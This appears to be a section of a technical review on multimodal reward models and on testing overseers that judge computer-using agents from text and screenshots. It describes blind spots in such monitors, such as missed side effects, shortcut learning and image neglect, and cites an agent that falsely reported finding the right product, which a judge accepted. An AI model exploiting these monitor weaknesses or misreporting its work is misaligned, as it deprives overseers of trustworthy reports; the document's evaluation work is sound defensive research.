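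The backbone is the same in every row, so it can't explain the 17.6-point range on RewardBench. The best text sets clearly beat the best image set, but the model trained on SHP, a text set, did worse than all three image-trained models in the table. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that virtually any text preference data works better for text judging than image preferences alone. Ultra-Hard also beat the full mixture with about 2% as many pairs, perhaps because four-fifths of the mixture was about images.

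### Two VLMs with the same reference LLM

The backbone matters even when the preference data is the same. Zhang and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B on the full mixture, and they tried averaging the scores of several reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Average of the two | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| Average of the two plus text-only Qwen3-8B | 88.3 | 77.1 |

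InternVL3-8B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B at judging text by 5.1 and 7.5 points, although Choi and colleagues matched both VLMs to the same text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. How developers turn a language model into a VLM therefore seems to affect how well it judges text. The two VLMs' scores fell by similar amounts on IFEval, the test of written instructions, so IFEval would not have predicted this gap. Qwen2.5-VL did better on image benchmarks, averaging 81.0 to InternVL3's 78.1.

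The main result is harder to generalize because the direct comparison between multimodal and text-only backbones used only Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker text judge than InternVL3. A reward model built on InternVL3 might have come much closer to the text-only Qwen2.5 model, or even matched it.

An earlier comparison of backbones in *BaseReward* shows a much larger gap on RM-Bench, where InternVL3 scores 69.5 and Qwen2.5-VL scores 50.2. The Qwen2.5-VL score is doubtful, because what appears to be the same setup scores 65.8 elsewhere in the paper.

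Zhang and colleagues recommend training a separate reward model for text and choosing between it and the multimodal one depending on the type of input. The last row of the table gives this some support. They credit the improvement to the greater diversity of the combined models, but the reason may instead be that Qwen3-8B is the best text judge of the three.

If the reward model is chosen by input type, all the answers to one question should go to the same model. The training loss fixes only the differences between a model's scores, so a 3 from one model needn't mean the same as a 3 from another. The software also has to decide what counts as a text question. If it only checks whether an image is attached, it will send a text question with a blank image to the multimodal judge, which may be weaker on text.

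### Other comparisons on text

Multimodal judges do better in two less controlled comparisons. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) lists the scores of its multimodal reward model, built on InternLM2-7B, beside those of a text-only reward model with the same backbone.

| Test | Text-only | Multimodal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 99.2 | 90.8 | −8.4 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 69.5 | 83.8 | +14.3 |
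| RewardBench, safety | 87.2 | 87.8 | +0.6 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.5 | 90.0 | −4.5 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.7 | 65.5 | +3.8 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.4 | 55.9 | −15.5 |
| RM-Bench, code | 49.7 | 51.7 | +2.0 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 85.5 | 93.8 | +8.3 |

In the paper, the multimodal model has the higher overall score on both benchmarks, 88.6 to 87.6 on the first and 68.8 to 67.1 on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench lead is questionable because the multimodal model's four subject scores average 66.7, slightly below the text-only model's 67.1. The published 68.8 is close to the average of its easy, normal and hard scores, but the two averages should match, as they do for the text-only model.

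The drop in mathematics is the more useful result, since several released VLMs also got worse at mathematical problems. But the two reward models were trained on different preference data, so the data, rather than the backbone, could explain both this drop and the large gains on hard chat and safety.

*FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that write out their reasoning. Ko and colleagues made FLEX-VL-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. JudgeLRM-7B is a text-only judge with the same language backbone as FLEX-VL-7B. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge agreed with the labels on two text benchmarks.

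| Judge | JudgeLM (GPT-4o's labels) | PandaLM (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B, published result | 83.7 | 78.3 |
| JudgeLRM-7B, rerun by Ko and colleagues | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| FLEX-VL-7B | 84.2 | 76.8 |

FLEX-VL-7B beat the rerun on both tests, but on human labels it was 1.5 points behind JudgeLRM's published result. Its lead on JudgeLM may also come partly from its training data, because Ko and colleagues kept only examples whose ratings matched GPT-4o's. A VLM can evidently become a competent text judge, but Ko and colleagues did not test whether the text-only model would have done better with the same 1,000 training examples.

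### Judging skills learned from text

Much of what a judge learns from text carries over to images. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the multimodal judge FLEX-VL-7B entirely on text. They used 1,000 of JudgeLRM's reasoned verdicts on text answers, selected for long reasoning and ratings that matched GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning took about an hour and a half on two graphics cards.

On VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult comparisons about images, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 48.6%. LLaVA-Critic-7B, trained on 113,000 judging examples with images, scored 43.7%. None of these scores is better than random guessing, so the results on a second benchmark are more convincing. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, which compares models' verdicts with human ones, accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 42.5% to 65.5%.

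Ko and colleagues found that training on more text examples kept improving text judging but made image judging worse, so they stopped at 1,000 examples. Image training can cause the reverse, in which a model forgets some of its ability with text.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, used far more text. They started with InternVL3.5-8B and trained it in stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons, then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences, rewarding correct verdicts in the required format.
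2. They continued with 20,000 comparisons about images and videos, but replaced each picture or video with a written caption. They mixed in some of the earlier text examples to limit forgetting, then trained the model to reproduce its caption-based reasoning when it saw the picture itself.
3. They finished with 20,000 comparisons that included the actual images and videos.

The table shows the effect on VL-RewardBench of leaving out each part.

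| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and video preferences only | 66.6% |
| All stages | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3% |
| Without learning from its caption-based reasoning | 73.4% |
| Without the final image and video stage | 72.6% |

Leaving out the text stage lowered the score by 7.1 points, more than twice as much as leaving out the final stage with real images. The text stage was by far the largest, so some of its benefit may come from the amount of training. Wang and colleagues couldn't easily test this, because image preferences are scarce and expensive. Their main results cover only images and video, so they don't show how the later stages affected the way the model judges text.

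The single-dataset experiments in *BaseReward* help show which skills carry over. The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a broad set of comparisons about images, and on the part of VL-RewardBench that tests whether a judge notices invented visual details.

| Training preferences | Type | Multimodal RewardBench | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR | Images | 69.8 | 95.5 |
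| RLAIF-V | Images | 65.3 | 92.4 |
| R1-Reward | Images | 67.9 | 78.4 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| Ultra-Hard | Text | 68.5 | 62.6 |

Training on text preferences worked about as well as training on image preferences on the broad benchmark, which includes mathematics, safety and general knowledge. It helped much less with detecting invented details. A judge can learn from text what a sound argument or a safe answer looks like, but checking an answer against a picture seems to require training on images.

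### Judges that neglect the image

Multimodal judges often give too little weight to the image when they compare answers about it. This is a different fault from damaged judgment on text, because a judge that ignored every image could still grade essays perfectly. When judging text, a model should ignore irrelevant images.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges neglect images by removing the images from two benchmarks. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and LLaVA-1.6-34B's rose by one percentage point. The largest drop for any of the six judges on either benchmark was 4 points.

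They think the judges were choosing the more informative answer, the one with more explanation and detail, whether or not it was true. To test this, they asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge in each group, with and without a correction method called BIRCH.

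| Answer people preferred | Share of pairs | Standard judging | With BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more informative one | 68% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| The less informative one | 32% | 26.3% | 45.3% |
| All pairs | 100% | 66.5% | 75.8% |

The judge scored 66.5% overall, but it did so badly on the second group that guessing would have been almost twice as accurate. If the two groups were equally large, its overall accuracy would be about 56%. Length explains only part of the gap between the groups, which shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6 when Zou and colleagues used pairs of similar length.

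They interpret the second group as cases where the more informative answer was wrong. Some people may have preferred a shorter or clearer answer, so the group probably doesn't test accuracy alone. Using GPT-4o both to label informativeness and to judge could also inflate GPT-4o's gap. But the three judges they list from other developers also had large gaps, from 40.6 to 60.2 points.

In BIRCH, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions, and compares the original answers with the merged one. This roughly doubles the time per judgment. GPT-4o still scores below 50% on the harder group, so the correction does not eliminate the preference for detail.

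Such a preference could also make a model worse at judging text, since a detailed essay can be wrong too. But Zou and colleagues did not compare the VLMs with their text-only counterparts, so there is no reason to attribute the preference to image training.

A judge may misread an image, or read it correctly but not use what it read. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguished these failures in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They changed only a visual fact in correct answers, such as a color, count or position, and kept the reasoning plausible. They then checked whether each judge preferred the original answer, and asked it directly about the altered fact.

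| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Judge misread the image | Judge read it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| FLEX-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge (trained by Park and colleagues) | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of its wrong verdicts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the right information but didn't apply it. The true share may be somewhat lower, because one correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that a model perceives a detail reliably. Judges did much better, with accuracy above 80%, when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone.

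Park and colleagues trained a judge to rank the correct version of each answer first, a version with a false visual fact second, and a version with both a false fact and bad reasoning last. Training FLEX-VL-7B this way cut wrong verdicts by about two-fifths. The improvement came from training in using images, so it isn't evidence about text judging.

Reward models can learn from their training data to neglect images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained InternVL2-8B separately on three sets of image preferences and tested each version on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the set used for training and 68.1% on examples from the other two. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy on the set used for training by only 2.8 points.

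The models had learned shortcuts in the text. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were standard answers with false details added, so a model could reject an answer for unnecessary description. A reward model trained on POVID without images scored 99.5% on new examples from the same set.

To measure the harm, Li and colleagues divided the test pairs from other datasets by whether reward models trained without images judged them correctly. The multimodal models were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only versions got wrong than on the pairs they got right. Some of this gap would appear even without shortcuts, because some pairs are hard for both models. But removing the images had little effect, which suggests that shortcuts explain a good part of the gap.

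Their remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the multimodal one and give each example the weight

weight = *L*ₜ / (*L* + *L*ₜ)

where *L* is the multimodal model's loss on the example and *L*ₜ is the text-only model's. If the losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only model finds the example easy, with a loss of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.17. The multimodal model therefore learns mostly from examples that the text alone doesn't settle. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on the same dataset fell by 1.2 points.

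### Text judging with a blank image attached

None of these studies gives a judge the same two text answers with and without a blank image. They also don't compare an unmodified VLM with its reference LLM as judges that write out their verdicts on text, without extra training in judging for either. *BaseReward* measures something close to the training effect on judging, but the attachment effect has to be inferred from other tasks.

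A judge that makes little use of what an image shows may still react to the presence of one. Adding a blank canvas changed several models' refusals, and an image could change verdicts on text in the same way, most likely when the two answers are close in quality.

The effect should depend on the type of judge. A reward model usually scores each answer separately. If a blank image lowers both scores by 0.8, from 2.1 and 1.6 to 1.3 and 0.8, the first answer still ranks higher, so a pairwise test would not detect the change. But a system that accepts any answer scoring above 1.5 would now reject both.

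A judge that reads both answers together has no such protection. Suppose it favors answer X by 0.4, and a blank image moves its preference by 0.6 towards whichever answer comes second. With X first, it now picks Y by 0.2. With X second, it picks X by 1.0. Presenting each pair in both orders would expose this, because the judge would pick the second answer both times. Judges can favor one position even without a blank image. Ko and colleagues found that their judge, especially the version that also accepts audio, tended to favor the first answer.

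## Testing an overseer that reads both text and screenshots

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software by clicking and typing. A model that oversees one usually receives screenshots along with text, such as the agent's actions and stated reasoning. Several research teams have varied what such models receive, but the screenshots usually contained relevant evidence, so the results combine the value of that evidence with any effect of merely attaching an image. A good test needs extra conditions to separate the two.

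### Judges with and without screenshots

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *RiOSWorld*, gave agents 492 risky tasks, involving things like phishing emails and destructive commands. GPT-4o read each agent's responses and judged whether the agent had intended the risky act. The researchers compared its judgments with and without screenshots, using runs by two agents and three versions of the judge's prompt. In all six comparisons, the average share of runs judged unsafe changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but it changed much more in some categories.

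| Task category | Agent judged | Examples in judge's prompt | Judged unsafe, text only | Judged unsafe, with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | GPT-4o | no | 71.9% | 100% |
| Office | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 63.6% | 100% |
| Account | GPT-4o | no | 82.1% | 53.6% |
| Account | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| Files | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 69.6% | 43.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that office programs have complex screens, and that in account tasks the judge needs to see where the agent is about to click or type. They don't discuss the file tasks. The shifts also depended on the prompt. With the other two prompts, screenshots left Claude's office figure unchanged. There are only 22 office tasks, so the rise from 63.6% to 100% comes from eight runs. The study has no human labels for these verdicts, so we can't tell whether the screenshots corrected errors or caused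 them.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 931 runs by phone-using agents. Adding the agent's reasoning and a list of on-screen elements to a judge that already had three screenshots raised accuracy only from 83.8% to 84.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 87.1% to 89.9% for GPT-5-mini. They did not test the same judge without screenshots, but they tested another that works mainly from text, and the table compares it with their screenshot judge. The table's figures for the share of failed runs each judge accepted are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

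| Model | Accuracy, text → screenshots | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.2% → 90.8% | 12% → 14% | 11.4% → 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% → 90.9% | 13% → 15% | 11.6% → 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% → 86.0% | 7% → 14% | 33.1% → 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.6% → 85.7% | 23% → 22% | 8.7% → 7.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.9% → 84.9% | 27% → 25% | 6.5% → 6.7% |

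The screenshot judge was more accurate with every model. With the first three, however, it accepted more failed runs and was more accurate only because it rejected fewer successful ones. Someone who wanted an overseer to catch failures might reasonably prefer the less accurate judge. The two judges also had different prompts, so the screenshots may not explain all of the difference.

A screenshot can also make a judge flag fewer problems without making its flags more reliable. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini judge web agents' runs. They gave it a screenshot of the final web page, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, links and labels), both or neither. The judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had caused unwanted side effects. The F1 score combines the share of real successes the judge found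 with the share of its claimed successes that were real.

| Input | F1 for success | Side effects caught | Side-effect alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.7 | 76.4% | 7.2% |
| Accessibility tree | 71.7 | 70.8% | 7.2% |
| Screenshot | 70.8 | 31.9% | 6.6% |
| Both | 70.6 | 31.9% | 6.5% |

Adding a screenshot to the tree barely changed the success score but cut the share of side effects caught by more than half. The percentages are consistent with 72 real side effects among the benchmark's 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. Flagging runs at random would be correct about 6.5% of the time, and this judge hardly did better with any input. It flagged roughly 710 runs with the tree and 350 with both inputs. The screenshot seems to have made the judge less likely to flag a run, much as a blank canvas shifted some models' refusals, but no better at recognizing side effects.

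Some judgments do need images. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, asked people to record themselves doing pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair, which produced competent-looking recordings of the wrong task. In one, the instruction specified a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows a pentagon. An overseer reading only a log of clicks and drags could easily miss the difference.

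With the instruction and action log but no screenshots, a judge accepted 181 of 273 wrong recordings and rejected 46 of 251 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on wrong and correct recordings, was 57.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers don't give a score for the same recordings with all inputs. But the judge appears to be Qwen 3.6 27B, which scored 77.6% on the harder part of the benchmark and 96.0% on the easier part with all inputs, so the screenshots probably helped a lot. One screenshot isn't enough, though, since balanced accuracy was 49.1% with only the instruction and the final screenshot.

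Without screenshots, a judge may also have to rely on the agent's account of what happened. In an example from AgentRewardBench, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this claim.

Even relevant images can make verdicts worse. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) tested judges that rank five possible next steps for a web agent. When three general-purpose models were given a checklist for the task, adding screenshots lowered their ranking scores in all 12 comparisons. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with people on 79% of comparisons when it read text records of the agents' runs, and on 68% when it also received animated screen recordings. With the recordings alone, it agreed on 48% but stated higher confidence. That test had 25 tasks, so the drop from 79%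 to 68% is about three verdicts.

The best input can vary even among office programs. For the two models tested in *AJ-Bench* (2026), screenshots alone worked best for Word, and screenshots with the accessibility tree worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both.

### Turning screenshots into text first

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether web agents' answers rest on evidence the agents saw. Their judge lists the visible text and relevant visual details in the screenshots, then matches this list to the agent's claims and decides whether the evidence supports them. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people for each type of input, using the same judge model and runs throughout.

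| Judge's input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots, plus text recognized earlier | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Text extracted from the screenshots beat the best image input by 17 to 33 points. A vision-language model had to read the screenshots to produce that text, so the result doesn't show that text-only models make better overseers. Breaking the work into smaller steps may explain much of the gain, and reducing the image resolution may have made small print unreadable.

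AgentRewardBench shows almost no benefit from a similar step. One of its judges had an F1 of 69.7 when given a written caption of the final screenshot and 69.5 when given the screenshot itself. That judge received only one image, whereas runs in EVIDENT could last 50 steps, so extraction may help mainly when there are many screenshots.

With extraction, the judge can't recover a detail the extractor left out. Nam and colleagues describe a case in which a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list omitted the relevant details. On the AgentRewardBench tasks designed to require vision, 56.0% of the runs that judges accepted from captions had actually succeeded, compared with 61.2% of those they accepted from screenshots.

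### Building the test

The test starts with text cases that people have labeled as acceptable or containing a problem. Swapping the instructions between similar tasks, as in AgentHorizon, is a good way to create subtle problems. The wording and settings should stay the same throughout.

1. Score the reference LLM on the text cases (condition A).
2. Score the multimodal overseer on the same cases with no image (B).
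3. Run B again without changing anything, to measure ordinary variation.
4. Attach uninformative images to the same cases (C): a small white canvas, a large white canvas, a black canvas, an unrelated photograph and an unrelated screenshot. Report each separately.
5. Add cases with informative screenshots (D), and run these cases without an image and with a blank one too. In some, the text should be enough to decide. In others, only the screenshot should reveal the problem, or it should contradict the agent's account.

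The third step matters even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make answers repeatable. Wang and colleagues ran their screenshot judge at that setting on 100 cases, three times with each of the five models. The standard deviation of its scores ranged from 0 to 4 points across models.

The blank image in step 5 lets a tester separate the effect of a screenshot's content from the effect of attaching an image. Suppose the overseer is right on 70% of these cases without an image (B), 66% with a blank image (C) and 78% with the real screenshot (D). The screenshot's content adds 12 points (D − C), but the overseer gains only 8 overall (D − B) because attaching any image lowers accuracy by 4. If the score with the real screenshot were 68%, a tester without a blank condition would conclude that the screenshots were harmful, even though their content added 2 points.

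A drop in performance after screenshots are removed doesn't prove that a model was reading the evidence in them. *CogArena* (2026) removed screenshots from agents doing four tasks, two of which presented all their content as text. Performance fell by 31% to 53% on all four, possibly because the agents had used the screenshots to find their way around the page. A more direct check is to replace the screenshot with one that shows a different outcome and see whether the model's verdict changes, as it should.

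### Reporting more than accuracy

Two overseers can have the same accuracy but make very different mistakes. In AgentHorizon's harder set, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had balanced accuracies of 77.6% and 77.4% when given each recording in a single request. Qwen accepted 38.5% of the wrong recordings and rejected 6.2% of the correct ones, while Gemini accepted 15.3% and rejected 30.0%. A report should therefore give both error rates for every condition.

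The balance between missed problems and false alarms also depends on how common problems are. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable actions. If 1% of 10,000 actions contain a problem, it misses 10 problems and raises 495 false alarms. A test set in which half the cases contain problems would not show how much work those false alarms create.

If the overseer gives each case a suspicion score, the tester should keep the scores as well as the verdicts. A blank image might raise every score by the same amount, so that the overseer flags more cases, but a new cutoff would fix this. If the image instead changes the order of the scores, no cutoff can fully restore the overseer's accuracy. To tell these apart, the tester can set the cutoff in each condition to give the same false alarm rate, say 5%, and compare the share of problems caught. This comparison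 doesn't test calibration, which the tester should check separately in each condition.

The tester should also count verdicts that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. When the only verdicts are "problem" and "acceptable", every change is one of these, so the two counts together give the influence rate directly. The tester should separately count replies that software can't read, because image training often damages formatting and a broken reply could otherwise look like poor judgment.

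### McNemar's test for changed verdicts

Suppose 500 text cases go to an overseer with and without a blank image. With the image, 30 verdicts worsen and 20 improve, for a net loss of 10 cases, or 2 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could easily be chance. It ignores the 450 cases on which the verdict stayed the same, because they don't favor either condition. With *w* verdicts worsening and *i* improving, the statistic is

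(*w* − *i*)² / (*w* + *i*) = (30 − 20)² / 50 = 2.0

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives about 20%. The result is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't show safety either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8, and a loss near 5 points could matter a great deal.

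Wang and colleagues, for example, compared two ways of choosing which eight screenshots a judge receives. The verdicts differed on 57 of 931 runs, with one method right on 30 and the other on 27. The statistic is 9 / 57, or 0.16, and *p* is about 0.69, so there is no sign that either method is better.

The repeated text-only run shows whether the blank image changes more verdicts than chance alone. Suppose the image changes 50 verdicts and the repeat changes 30, with 15 cases changing both times. Then 35 cases changed only with the image and 15 only in the repeat. McNemar's test on these counts gives (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8.0, with *p* about 0.005. This would be strong evidence that the image affects individual verdicts, even though the test for a net loss was inconclusive.

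Testing five uninformative images also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of the images had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one test gave a *p*-value below 0.05. To reduce this risk, the tester can name one main comparison in advance or require *p* below 0.01 for each of the five.

### How many cases the test needs

Let *d* be the share of verdicts that change and *δ* the net loss, both as fractions. The approximate number of cases needed is

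*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. In the example, *d* is 0.10 and *δ* is 0.02, so the test needs about 1,960 cases, almost four times as many as it had.

| Verdicts that change | Net loss to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | about 310 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 980 |
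| 10% | 2 points | about 1,960 |
| 20% | 2 points | about 3,920 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 7,850 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Halving the share of changed verdicts halves the number of cases needed, so reducing random variation, perhaps by taking a majority vote over several answers, can save many labels. But voting changes the overseer, so the result applies only if the deployed system also uses voting.

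These figures are for overall accuracy. To detect a 2-point rise in missed problems if 10% of verdicts change, the test needs about 1,960 cases that contain problems, plus enough acceptable ones to measure false alarms. Cases from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when estimating uncertainty.

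Human labels will probably cost more than the model runs. People spent more than 6,000 hours creating and reviewing AgentHorizon's 850 recordings, while GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per recording when it used tools to inspect the evidence. At that price, 1,960 cases would cost about $790 per run, or $6,300 for the overseer's eight runs (two without images, five with uninformative images and one with real screenshots). Short text cases should cost much less.

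### Choosing an overseer design

Using one multimodal model for everything is the simplest option. It needs only one set of cutoffs, and the model can detect when a screenshot contradicts the agent's account. However, any loss from image training can affect every text case, as can the attachment effect if the software adds unnecessary images. Good results on screenshots can also hide weaker judgment on text. This option is a sensible default if conditions A and B show similar rates of missed problems and false alarms, especially if the software can remove images known to be blank.

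If the reference LLM catches more problems in text, it is better to send text cases to it. The BaseReward study of reward models recommends this design. The team has to maintain and calibrate two models, but each case still needs only one of them. Problems can be missed when a case goes to the wrong model. For example, a report that an agent "applied the filter" looks like a text case, but only the screen may show that no filter was applied. The choice of model should therefore depend on whether a screenshot could change the verdict, not on whether the report is text. When the software can't tell, the multimodal model is the safer choice.

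Transcribing screenshots first is most attractive for long runs. It adds a step, but people can inspect the resulting text and several judges can reuse it. It also makes the system depend on what the extractor recorded. Letting the judge open the original screenshots could reduce that dependence, though it doesn't help every model. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% when it could inspect the recording with tools and 68.6% when it received everything at once. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, scoring 70.4% compared with 77.6%. The two setups also differed in image resolution and other details, so selective viewing may not fully explain these differences in score.

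A team could also run two overseers and investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. If their errors were independent, two overseers that each missed 10% of problems would together miss only 1%, and two false-alarm rates of 5% would combine to nearly 10%. But real errors overlap. Wang and colleagues found 18 failed runs that at least four of five GPT-5-mini judges wrongly accepted. For 17 of those runs, at least four of the five matching Qwen judges also accepted the failure, so a second model would have added little protection in those cases.
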